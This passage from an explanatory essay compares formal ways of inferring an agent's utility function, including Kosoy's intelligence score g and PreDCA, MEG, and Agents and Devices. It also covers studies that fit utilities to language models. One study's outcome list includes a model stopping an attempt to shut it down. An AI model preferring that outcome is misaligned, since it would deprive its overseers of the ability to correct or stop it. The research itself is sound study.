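where π is drawn from the baseline ξ. G\* is the policy that G actually computes. L is a loss function, which works like a utility function with the sign reversed, so lower is better and the inequality points the other way. ζ is now a prior over hypotheses that describe the physical world and the outputs of programs together.

L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) is the loss we should expect if G's policy were π. To calculate it, we work out which computations physics is running under each hypothesis. We then keep only the possibilities in which G acts as π would, and take the expected loss over them. A hypothesis in this theory can leave some probabilities open, in which case L_pol uses the ones that give the highest expected loss.

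In the second step, G has to match π only on histories that G has really lived through. If someone runs a copy of the drone's program and feeds it memories of a flight that never happened, the calculation doesn't require that copy's actions to match π. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* limits the requirement this way because an agent can't learn anything unless it can trust its own memory, though it calls this part of the definition tentative.

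The symbol ⌜G⌝ stands for G's source code. It appears in the formula partly because the loss may depend on which program is the agent. For example, "maximise my own happiness" refers to a different person for each agent that adopts it, whereas "maximise Alice's happiness" does not. A score that couldn't refer to the agent's own code couldn't test selfish goals.

The code stays the same on both sides of the inequality, and only the policy changes. So g compares what G does with other things G might have done in the same place in the world, not with what programs with better hardware or more influence might have done. A drone with a weak motor can still get a high g if it uses that motor well.

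No program can have an infinite g if the baseline gives every policy some probability, because the baseline will sometimes draw the program's own policy. But g can still be as high as we like in principle. According to the article, in a version of the theory with no time limit, a program should be able to get its own source code by a standard programming trick and then search through policies until it finds one close enough to the best. Nobody could run such a program in practice.

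This definition fixes the loss function in advance, so it gives a separate score for each goal we might attribute to G. The earlier definition of goal-directed intelligence, which Kosoy calls Cartesian because the agent is separate from its environment, tests only whether some prior and some utility function would explain the policy, and so whether something is an agent at all. Kosoy has said that the article fixed the loss function only because it didn't need more, and that it would be straightforward to write a Cartesian version with a fixed goal or a physical version without one. She was optimistic that g is close to correct but thought the details were still debatable.

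## How does the score pick out a utility function, and does it work?

The score g can't choose a utility function by itself, because no function gets a higher g than the behaviour-matching one. In a talk on an alignment proposal called PreDCA, Kosoy combined g with a preference for simple functions. Under her rule, the probability that a program G has the utility function U is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[π does at least as well as G by U]

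where π is a policy drawn from the baseline. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so an observer works out the right-hand side for every candidate and then divides by the total. The denominator is 2^(−g), so the rule can also be written as

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(g − K(U)).

The observer therefore ranks utility functions by g − K(U), and a lead of one bit doubles the odds.

The rule implicitly assumes a planner that keeps drawing policies from the baseline until it finds one that does at least as well by U as G does. If only a few policies are that good, each is quite likely to be the one it picks. Bayes's rule with the prior 2^(−K(U)) then gives the formula above. The formula therefore assumes that G is better at getting what it wants than a typical draw from the baseline, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

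### The button program again

Suppose the utility function that counts green presses takes 8 bits to describe, the one that counts blue presses also takes 8, and a constant takes 3. (Real programming languages are less compact, but only the differences matter.) The behaviour-matching function also has to specify the program's exact presses. There are 211 sequences with at least 18 green presses, so a number from 1 to 211 can identify the program's sequence, which takes about 7.7 bits. If the instructions for using this number take another 3 bits, the behaviour-matching function has a K of 8 + 7.7 + 3 = 18.7.

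With a baseline that makes every sequence of presses equally likely, the totals are:

| Utility function | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each green press | 12.3 | 8 | 4.3 |
| 1 for blue in rounds 7 and 13, 1 for green otherwise | 20 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 1 for each blue press | 0.00003 | 8 | −8 |
| 1 for green in rounds 7 and 13, 1 for blue otherwise | 0 | 18.7 | −18.7 |

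The five planner-reward pairs all fit the program perfectly, and the rule handles most of their reward functions well. It gives the zero reward a low probability because every policy scores equally under it. It also rejects the two rewards under which the program does badly, along with the planners that would explain the failure. This prevents the worst mistake an AI could make, concluding that someone wants the opposite of what they are pursuing.

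The behaviour-matching function is not ruled out. Green is ahead by 3 bits, or odds of 8 to 1, and those are the 3 bits we allowed for instructions.

One function in between rewards blue in round 7 and green in every other round, so the program's only mistake is in round 13. The program then scores 19 out of 20, and 21 sequences do at least as well, so g is 15.6. Specifying one round out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, which brings K to 15.3 and the total to 0.3. The function that makes round 13 the exception instead has the same total.

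If these seven functions were the only candidates, green would have a probability of about 80%, the behaviour-matching function 10%, and the two in-between functions 5% each. The observer would put the chance that the program wants blue in round 7 at 15%. But in a language that needed no extra instructions to handle exceptions, green would fall to 33% and the chance of blue in round 7 would rise to 50%. The observer's opinion about what the same program wants therefore depends on the choice of programming language.

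### Why copying the program always comes close

The near-tie isn't a coincidence of these numbers. Suppose the baseline makes 2^n policies equally likely. Take any utility function U, and list the policies from best to worst by U. By the definition of g, exactly 2^(n − g) policies do at least as well as the program's own, so the program's policy is somewhere in the first 2^(n − g) places. A number of n − g bits is enough to give its place. Someone who has U and this number can rebuild the list and look up the policy, which means that

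K(policy) ≤ K(U) + (n − g) + overhead.

The overhead covers the instructions for building the list, a description of the prior, and a few bits to mark where the number ends.

The behaviour-matching function consists of the program's policy and a short routine that compares actions with it. Its own g is n, because only one policy matches perfectly. Its total is therefore at least n − K(policy) minus the length of that routine. Substituting the inequality above gives

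total for the behaviour-matching function ≥ g − K(U) − (a slightly larger overhead),

where g is still the score for U. Nothing in the argument depends on what U is, so the behaviour-matching function can't trail any utility function by more than the overhead. The argument does need a prior that a program can compute, since otherwise nobody could build the list.

This holds even if the policies aren't equally likely. We can lay them along a ruler from best to worst under U, giving each a length equal to its baseline probability. The program's policy lies somewhere in the first 2^(−g) of the ruler, and the wider its segment, the fewer bits it takes to point to it. The number of bits needed is about the g of the behaviour-matching function minus the g of U. So U's lower g cancels what it saves by being simpler than a copy of the program, apart from the overhead.

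An overhead of a few dozen bits is tiny compared with the description of a person, but thirty bits corresponds to odds of about a billion to one. The derivation only limits how far the behaviour-matching function can fall behind the sensible one. It doesn't show that the function falls behind at all, so a defender of the rule can't conclude from it that the overhead always favours the sensible function by about that much.

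The same inequality creates a problem for g − K(U) as a measure of how much a program deserves to be called an agent, a use Kosoy also proposed. With equally likely policies, the best total any utility function can reach is about n − K(policy), which is the number of bits by which the policy can be compressed. By this measure, a program that always presses green is more of an agent than almost any other program. Its g is 20 for the utility function that favors green, so its total is 20 − 8 = 12 bits, while the button program's best total is 4.3.

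### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The button program's slips looked random, so listing them added 10.7 bits to K, while matching them added only 7.7 bits to g. Mistakes that follow a pattern take fewer bits to describe. Suppose a different program presses blue in every round whose number ends in 7 and green in all others, and that this pattern takes 10 bits to describe, so the behaviour-matching function has a K of 18.

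| Length of the run | Total for wanting green | Total for wanting blue in rounds that end in 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 12.3 − 8 = 4.3 | 20 − 18 = 2 |
| 100 rounds | 55.9 − 8 = 47.9 | 100 − 18 = 82 |

After 20 rounds, the rule slightly favours green. After 100 rounds, the other function leads by 34 bits, or about 17 billion to one. Its lead keeps growing because every ten more rounds add ten bits to its score and only about five to the score for green.

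The rule gives this answer whether the program wants blue in those rounds or wants green and has a fault that recurs every ten rounds. Most human biases recur in this way, which is why psychologists can study them. If policies are equally likely, the rule would therefore classify a person's most predictable biases as wants, and observing more of their behaviour would raise the probability it assigns to that interpretation.

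A reader of a summary of Kosoy's talk objected that the rule seems to return the function "1 for acting exactly like this brain, 0 otherwise" if every sequence of actions is equally likely and a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain. The brain's description length is fixed, but the reward for matching it grows with every action.

Nobody takes that many actions in a lifetime, but the rule applies to the whole policy. Suppose a brain takes 10^15 bits to specify, and each step brings one of two possible observations. Within 50 steps, the person might face more than 10^15 different histories. If the prior gives each of these some probability, an exact copy of the brain gains a bit for each of them. The copy would soon score far higher than any simpler account of what the person wants.

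### A baseline that favours simple policies

Another reader answered that the baseline Kosoy and Appel suggest in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* avoids this problem because it favours simple policies. The reader argued that a utility function much simpler than the brain would then get almost as high a g as the copy, because the only policies that do better by it would be too complex for the baseline to draw often.

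The new baseline stops the copy's score from growing without limit. If the baseline draws the person's policy with a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the policy's description, then the copy's g is about K however many actions the person takes. The copy's description is also about K bits long, so its total stays close to zero.

But the second half of the reader's answer is wrong if simplicity means description length alone. As with Kosoy's early attempt to define goal-directedness, describing a policy as "whatever policy is best by U" takes only a few more bits than describing U. The baseline therefore draws this policy with a probability not much below 2^(−K(U)). Since the policy does at least as well as the agent, g can't be more than a few bits above K(U). So no utility function can have a total much above zero, and the copy's total is already about zero.

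This makes the rule nearly useless. Take the simplicity baseline from earlier, which draws "always green" with probability 1/32 and the button program's exact sequence with probability 1/32,768:

| Utility function | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each green press | at most 5 | 8 | at most −3 |
| 1 for blue in rounds 7 and 13, 1 for green otherwise | 15 | 18.7 | −3.7 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 3 | −3 |

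The three totals are within about one bit of each other, and the constant function, which the equally likely baseline rejected, now scores as well as green. The rule therefore barely distinguishes an agent that wants green from one that wants nothing, though it still rejects the function that counts blue presses, whose total is about −8.

### Charging for computing time

"Whatever policy is best by U" is a short description of a policy that may take enormous work to find. Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence accounts for this by adding the logarithm of running time to the length of a description. Making the same change to the rule for utility functions breaks the derivation of the near-tie. Rebuilding the list of 2^n policies takes at least 2^n steps, which adds at least n bits to the complexity of describing the policy through U. The inequality then no longer shows that the copy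 has low complexity.

A test case combines the button program with the puzzle whose statement takes 100 bits and whose only answer takes 1,000. The new program enters the right answer, then plays the 20 rounds as before. Bit counts now include the logarithm of running time, both in the description of the utility function and in the baseline, so the answer still counts for about 1,000 bits.

| Utility function | g | Cost | g − cost |
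|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for the right answer, 1 for each green press | about 1,005 | 108 | 897 |
| 100 for the right answer, 1 for blue in rounds 7 and 13, 1 for green otherwise | about 1,015 | 118.7 | 896 |
| 1 for doing exactly what the program does | about 1,015 | about 1,019 | −4 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The rule does much better here than in any earlier case. The exact copy loses to the sensible functions by about 900 bits, because it has to contain the 1,000-bit answer or the search for it, while they only have to check whether an answer is right. The constant function loses by the same amount. The machine with the stuck button, which had looked like an ideal agent, now has a total of at most −3, while the puzzle solver has 897.

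The score needs both penalties. If the utility function's running time isn't penalized, a short program can describe the copy by searching for the answer. The copy's penalty then drops from 1,019 bits to about 119, which puts it back in a near-tie.

The two functions at the top of the table are still only one bit apart, though, and they disagree about which button an AI should cover in round 7. Penalizing computation time separates the program's wants from its skill, because skill is hard to reconstruct from a description of the goal, but it doesn't separate wants from slips. A slip such as "blue in rounds 7 and 13" takes no work to compute, so an observer can move it from the agent's list of mistakes to its list of wants with almost no net change in the score. Applied to a person, the rule might correctly identify that a man wants to be healthy but fail to determine whether he also wants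 the cigarette he lights every evening.

How much the penalty helps with the exact copy depends on the agent. Real programs run for far fewer than 2^1,000 steps. Running for 10^12 steps adds only 40 bits, so the penalty for copying such a program is never much larger than the length of its source code. If that code is a short planning routine plus a short description of a goal, the goal can beat the copy by only about the length of the routine plus those 40 bits. The penalty is much more useful for an agent whose skill is stored in its code, like a trained neural network with billions of parameters.

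In general, with both penalties in place, a utility function beats the copy if specifying how to do as well as the agent takes more information than describing the utility function. It isn't obvious whether people meet this condition, because human skill takes a great deal of information to specify, but human wants may as well.

### Simpler versions of what people want

Another objection to Kosoy's rule is that even a clear winner can be the wrong function. An ordinary person might want human happiness as measured by certain chemicals in the brain, or happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser, which wouldn't include keeping everyone's brain in a vat full of those chemicals. The person's behaviour probably does about equally well by both, since ordinary behaviour doesn't involve putting brains in vats. If the chemical version is simpler, the rule selects it.

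The preference could be overwhelming. If the wiser version takes 50 more bits to describe, the odds against it are about 10^15 to 1 before the observer considers any difference in g.

The person's whole policy contains some evidence the other way, because it includes what they would do if offered a place in a vat, and most people would refuse. By the chemical version of happiness, refusing is a mistake, so more baseline policies do as well as the person and g is lower. But the refusals have to be worth more than 50 bits in total to change the result. This evidence is also limited to wants that already affect the person's choices. If a wiser version of them would care about something they have never thought about and would now ignore, their present policy gives no sign of it.

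A stronger preference for simplicity makes this objection more serious, unlike the brain-copy objection. Penalising complexity heavily enough to exclude a copy of someone's quirks also penalises the subtle parts of what they value.

### Rewards for the state of the world

We could also forbid the behaviour-matching function outright. It assigns a number to what the agent has *done*, while most goals are about how the world turns out. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), an earlier essay by Kosoy, makes this distinction precise.

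The essay is mainly about agents that care about things they don't see. A woman in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity will probably never observe the person she saves, so her reward has to depend on the state of the environment. But if a state is only a label in somebody's model, two states might differ in reward even though no experiment could tell them apart.

Kosoy's solution is to define a state by its consequences. An *instrumental state* specifies the probability of every future observation for every course of action the agent might take. Two situations are the same state if no course of action could reveal a difference between them. An *instrumental reward function* gives each state a number. A small change in the state can't cause a jump in the reward, and the reward for a lottery between two states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

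The essay proves that this is equivalent to a definition in terms of experiments. For every instrumental reward function, there is some experiment the agent could carry out from the present state, with a payoff for each result, whose expected payoff equals the reward. The agent needn't ever want to carry out the experiment. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips controls a machine inside a closed box. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so makes the machine thrash and wreck the paperclips. So the agent keeps the shutter closed most of the time, even though what it wants is inside the box.

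If the reward can also depend on the remembered history, the behaviour-matching function qualifies again. Kosoy thought that being optimal for a purely instrumental reward "seems like a stronger condition", but the essay doesn't show how much stronger.

The button program suggests that whether the restriction to instrumental rewards works depends on how much the environment's state records about past actions. If a press has no effect on anything that happens later, the state is the same after a green press as after a blue one. No instrumental reward can then favour either colour, so the restriction excludes the sensible function as well as the behaviour-matching one.

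Suppose a lamp on the panel shows the colour of the last press. Wanting green can then be expressed as a reward for a green lamp, which is allowed. Wanting blue in rounds 7 and 13 is also allowed, since the reward can favour a blue lamp when 13 or 7 rounds are left and a green lamp otherwise. The number of rounds left is part of the state because an experimenter could discover it by pressing buttons until the panel stopped working. If the panel worked forever and had no clock, the reward couldn't distinguish those two rounds from the others, and the program would count as making mistakes in them.

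People's actions leave traces in bank records, photographs and other people's memories, and a reward function can refer to those traces. It can therefore still copy someone's behaviour, by rewarding records that show exactly that behaviour. But it must also describe how to read the records, which makes it longer, so the restriction does help a little.

The restriction to instrumental rewards also excludes some goals that people have. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that throws itself in front of a bullet. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it dies, then every future after its death is the same instrumental state, whether or not the client survives. Any instrumental reward must give those futures the same number, so an observer who allowed only such rewards could never conclude that the robot died to save someone. The essay discusses ways around this, but the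 simplest is to allow rewards that no experiment by the agent can detect, which gives up the restriction.

### Perfect agents and imperfect ones

When Kosoy outlined PreDCA, she noted that it doesn't require people to be perfect agents, since g can be finite. She suspected that a finite g would leave the utility function "somewhat ambiguous", but thought this ambiguity could probably be resolved arbitrarily, or perhaps by a method that avoids risk. She also said that working out the details would take a lot more research.

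An arbitrary choice among the remaining functions is fine when they recommend similar actions. In the button example, they recommend covering opposite buttons in rounds 7 and 13, and in the puzzle example, an advantage of 900 bits over the exact copy didn't remove this disagreement. So a high g doesn't by itself make the ambiguity small. The important quantity is the drop in g − K(U) from the best function to the first one that would lead an AI to do something harmful.

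The ambiguity would remain even if the agent were perfect. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's account of her research programme, includes a conjecture about agents' utility functions. A reader asked whether one could change the function far from the agent's best policy without affecting which policy is best. Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture "obviously false" as stated. For example, one can pick an action the agent never takes and set the utility of everything that follows it to zero.

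The rule handles changes of this kind fairly well. Suppose the utility function counts green presses, except that the whole run is worth 0 if the first press is blue. The program starts with green, so it still scores 18. The number of sequences that do at least as well falls from 211 to 191, because 20 of them began with blue. That raises g by only 0.14 bits. If the extra clause takes 10 bits to describe, the modified function trails by almost 10 bits, or nearly 1,000 to 1. A clause about the program's slips is harder to reject, because it raises g by most of the bits needed to describe it.

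There is no sign yet of a version of the rule that fixes this. A year after publishing *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy wrote that she had found no new problems with the framework but had made little progress on its open ones, because she had spent most of the year on another part of the theory, about how fast agents can learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames PreDCA Physicalist Superimitation and still describes it as a hypothesised protocol. According to a later review of the same article, the programme has more open problems ready to work on than it has researchers. Kosoy has since lectured on the programme and proved results about learning, and she now lists value learning as one alignment strategy among others.

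## Can goals be attributed by how well they predict or explain a system?

Kosoy's rule favors utility functions that the agent does well by. The main alternative is to favor those that predict what the agent does, whether or not it does well. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described two ways of predicting how a thing will behave. We can take the *physical stance* and work from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, or take the *intentional stance*, treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances on a few examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground. A neural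 network that plays Go is a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, so assuming that it wants to win is a much simpler way to predict its play. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

### Goals for any object

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, turns the intentional stance into a calculation. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and Oesterheld wanted a version precise enough for a world in which nobody has marked out the agents. The model world is a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life. An object is a pattern on some of the cells at a particular time, and a utility function gives a number to the world's whole history. The probability that an object s has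 the utility function u is then

P(u | s) = P(s | u) P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is a prior that favours simple utility functions. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put s there. Dividing by P(s) makes the probabilities of all the utility functions add up to 1.

Suppose an object occupies 8 cells, each on or off, so 256 patterns are possible. The object sends a signal that switches on a distant cell, and only 4 of the 256 patterns would do that. Someone who wanted the distant cell on would choose one of those 4 at random, so P(s | u) is 1/4. Someone who didn't care would be equally likely to choose any pattern, so P(s | u) is 1/256. If wanting the cell on takes 8 bits to describe and not caring takes 3, the two products are 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024 and 1/256 × 1/8 = 1/2,048. The object is therefore twice as likely to want the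 cell on as not to care.

Oesterheld's example of a poor candidate is a utility function that favours disorder, because almost everything increases disorder. If 200 of the patterns do so and this function also takes 8 bits, its product is 1/200 × 1/256 = 1/51,200. Wanting nothing is then 25 times as likely.

Kosoy's rule has the same form. Oesterheld leaves P(s | u) open, because a full definition would have to settle disputes about what counts as a rational choice. The example above assumes someone who picks at random among the patterns that do equally well, much as Kosoy's rule assumes for policies, so it has the same weakness. A utility function that rewards only this exact pattern needs 8 bits for the pattern and perhaps 3 for instructions. Its P(s | u) is 1, so its product is 1/2,048, half that of the sensible function.

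Oesterheld also treats "this is the object's goal" as equivalent to "whoever chose the object had this goal". That seems wrong for tools. A carpenter chooses a hammer to drive nails, but driving nails isn't the hammer's goal. Kosoy's g avoids this by comparing what a program does with other things the same program might have done. A hammer has no such alternatives, so it would score zero.

Rescaling a utility function causes a different problem. To decide which history is best, Oesterheld averages each object's possible utility functions, weighted by probability, and adds up the results for every object that ever exists. Doubling u leaves the object's preferences the same but doubles their weight in the total. Oesterheld sets this problem aside, but it seems worse for larger multiples. If "a million times u" takes 10 more bits than u, it is about 1,000 times less likely but counts a million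 times as much, so it contributes about 1,000 times as much to the average as u does. Limiting every utility to between 0 and 1, which Oesterheld mentions as an option, would prevent this.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with mechanical explanations as well as with each other. They call a system a *device* if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it better, and an *agent* if a goal does. They give the two kinds of explanation equal prior probability, so

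P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the probability that the agent explanations together give to the observed actions, and M_device is the same for the device explanations.

Their agents take a best action for their goal except with probability ε, when they take some other action at random. The observer doesn't know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. If each step has a single best action out of A, and the system takes it in k of T steps, the goal gives the actions a probability of

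1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × (A − 1)^(T − k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T.

For the button program, the goal of pressing green gives the 20 presses a probability of 1/(21 × 190) = 1/3,990, while a coin gives them 1/1,048,576. But a device that presses green with some fixed, unknown probability also gives them 1/3,990. If the goal and this device are the only two explanations, the program is 50% likely to be an agent, making it a borderline case like the thermostat.

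Goals are more useful for predicting a system that has to find its way around obstacles. Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small maze that contained four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle's goal was one of the balloons. In the device explanations, its next move depended only on its last move and the kind of square ahead of it.

| What the triangle did | Conclusion |
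|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Almost certainly a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent, by about 100,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Almost certainly a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 92% |

The slow route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the triangle was unlikely to reach that balloon by accident and the longer run included more moves to test predictions against. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back and went to a different one. Assuming a fixed goal predicted these moves worse than treating the triangle as a device, but assuming a goal that could occasionally change predicted them far better than either.

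Those devices were simple by design. If a device can be any program at all, then "plan the best route to the balloon" is also a device, and describing it takes only a fixed number of bits more than describing the goal, so an agent explanation could never beat a device explanation by much. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time, which also separated the sensible functions from the exact copy in Kosoy's rule. They warn that everything may then look like an agent, because agents would face no penalty for planning, and they suggest doubling the penalty for describing a goal to compensate. The result is a probability that depends on how the observer sets these penalties, and Orseau and colleagues accept that it is subjective.

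### The best prediction a goal can make

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the devices and compare a goal's predictions with pure chance. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/A) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, a is the action it takes in situation s, and A is the number of actions available. π_β is the noisily rational policy for U, as in the exponential model. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. π_β is the most random policy (the one with maximum entropy) among those with the same expected utility under U, so using it requires no assumptions about the agent beyond that expected utility.

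Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting β is ln 2 (about 0.69), which makes π_β move towards the cheese 80% of the time too. The average log probability that π_β assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for choosing at random, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

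Choosing the best β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If β stayed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average logarithm for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, wrongly suggesting that the mouse had become more interested in cheese. When β can vary, doubling the utilities only halves the best β.

When the observer doesn't know U, MEG is the highest score of any utility function in a chosen class. If that class lets U depend on the agent's actions, the behaviour-matching function gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting U depend only on selected features of the world, such as whether the mouse has the cheese. They accept that an observer who selects the wrong features may miss a strong goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured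 objectively.

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal at the far end of a cliff while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. For each policy, they calculated how well the reward it was designed for predicted it. They then trained a small neural network to find the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy.

| Policy | MEG for its own reward | MEG for the best function found |
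|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, with two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, with four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Makes mistakes 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Makes mistakes 40% of the time | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Makes mistakes 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

When there is one goal square, a policy's own reward can score higher than the function the network finds, because the network's search doesn't always find the best one.

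When there are four goal squares, the agent would get the same reward at any of them, but it always heads for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only the nearest squares therefore predicts its behavior better than its real reward does. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable, because fewer policies do well at the narrower goal, which makes success at it stronger evidence of a goal. But the narrower function is wrong about what the agent wants. If something blocked the nearest squares, an AI that relied on this function would have no reason to help the agent reach the others.

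The policies that make mistakes are more worrying. When a policy errs only one time in ten, the network finds a utility function that predicts the policy about ten times as well, by this measure, as the reward the policy was designed for. This is probably because π_β makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, while these policies are as likely to step towards the cliff as to make any other mistake. An observer who chose the utility function that best predicted such a policy would therefore choose the wrong one.

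Choosing goals by how well they predict behaviour can also favour a means over an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect an end only through some intermediate result, MEG for the intermediate result is at least as high as MEG for the end. Suppose the pizza drone affects whether its customer eats only through where the pizza lands. MEG is then at least as high for the goal of landing the pizza in the right place as for the goal of feeding the customer. An AI that inferred the goal about where the pizza lands might keep delivering pizzas to the customer's old address after the customer had moved.

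### Comparing prediction with success

This table compares the measures on the button program. All figures are in bits, and the last two columns show how much better each utility function predicts the 20 presses than a coin flip does.

| Utility function | g | MEG | *Agents and Devices* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each green press | 12.3 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 1 for blue in rounds 7 and 13, 1 for green otherwise | 20 | 20 | 15.6 |
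| 1 for each blue press | 0.00003 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | −4.4 |

Doubling any of these functions doesn't change any of the figures. The zero reward also scores badly on every measure. It does worse than a coin flip in the last column because the formula reserves some probability for mistakes, and an indifferent agent can't make any.

The measures differ on whether a program that presses green 18 times out of 20 wants blue. By g, it almost certainly doesn't. By MEG, wanting blue explains the presses exactly as well as wanting green, because β can be negative, which describes an agent that reliably chooses the worse option. The *Agents and Devices* formula has the same problem of opposite pairs when there are two buttons, because it includes agents that make mistakes more than half the time.

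MacDermott and colleagues keep MEG unsigned for simplicity, but note that an observer could make it negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. An observer could also exclude values of ε above one half. Either change would require the observer to assume that the agent does better than chance by its own goal, a normative assumption that is already built into g. Oesterheld similarly assumes that whoever chose the object was approximately rational.

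Prediction doesn't distinguish an agent's goals from its mistakes either. If we subtract 8 bits for the complexity of wanting green and 18.7 for the function that switches colour, wanting green scores higher by 1.3 bits with MEG and 3.1 with *Agents and Devices*, compared with 3 under Kosoy's rule. The two blue presses lower the simple goal's score by about the same amount whether they count as failures, as under g, or as surprises, as under the other measures.

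Both kinds of score also fall when an agent has a goal but lacks the ability to pursue it well. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the language model made a smaller share of optimal moves as the grids grew larger and had more walls, although its instructions stayed the same.

### Fitting utility functions to language models

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to predict language models' choices. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a ceramic coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time to average out any bias towards the first option. By default, their method needs answers for only about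 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible. The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

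The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's choices well, picking the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the pairs held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3% for the same kind of function fitted to random answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. More capable models generally gave answers that fitted a utility function better. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they also tended to choose the option with the highest fitted utility more often.

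Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that some of these values are alarming. For example, the fitted utilities implied different values for the lives of people from different countries, although the models' answers to direct questions contradicted this. The researchers also trained a small model to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

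### Are the fitted numbers the models' values?

A high score on held-out pairs shows that one list of numbers summarises a language model's answers to this kind of question, but not that the numbers extend to other outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites philosophers who argue that such representations are easy to obtain, and tests whether the preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

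They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes and checked whether the language model chose an outcome at least as often each time the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 passed in 41% of cases, or 59% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher, at 54% and 74%, so coherence didn't simply increase with capability.

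This test is strict, because a single dip from 50% to 48% anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure. The results are therefore compatible with a function that predicts 92% of choices between quite different outcomes. But an AI that used the fitted function to make decisions would often face variations on outcomes that nobody had asked about, and the results suggest the function would be less reliable on those variations.

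Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raised a similar concern that surveys of language models' cultural values may reflect the design of the survey. Language models also do not offer an easy way to infer a *person's* utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' judgements of how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $10 for one item and $6 for another, they should be willing to pay $4 to exchange the second for the first. The models' judgements were too inconsistent in this way for any single utility function to represent them faithfully.

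A more direct objection is that the fitted utilities may have little effect on what language models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the fitting on seven newer models and got an even better result, with 94.4% of held-out choices predicted correctly. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts from Chinese. The prompt named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the work won a competition. In one version it was an outcome the model ranked highly, and in the other it was one the model ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the prompts, themselves language models, compared the results:

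| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

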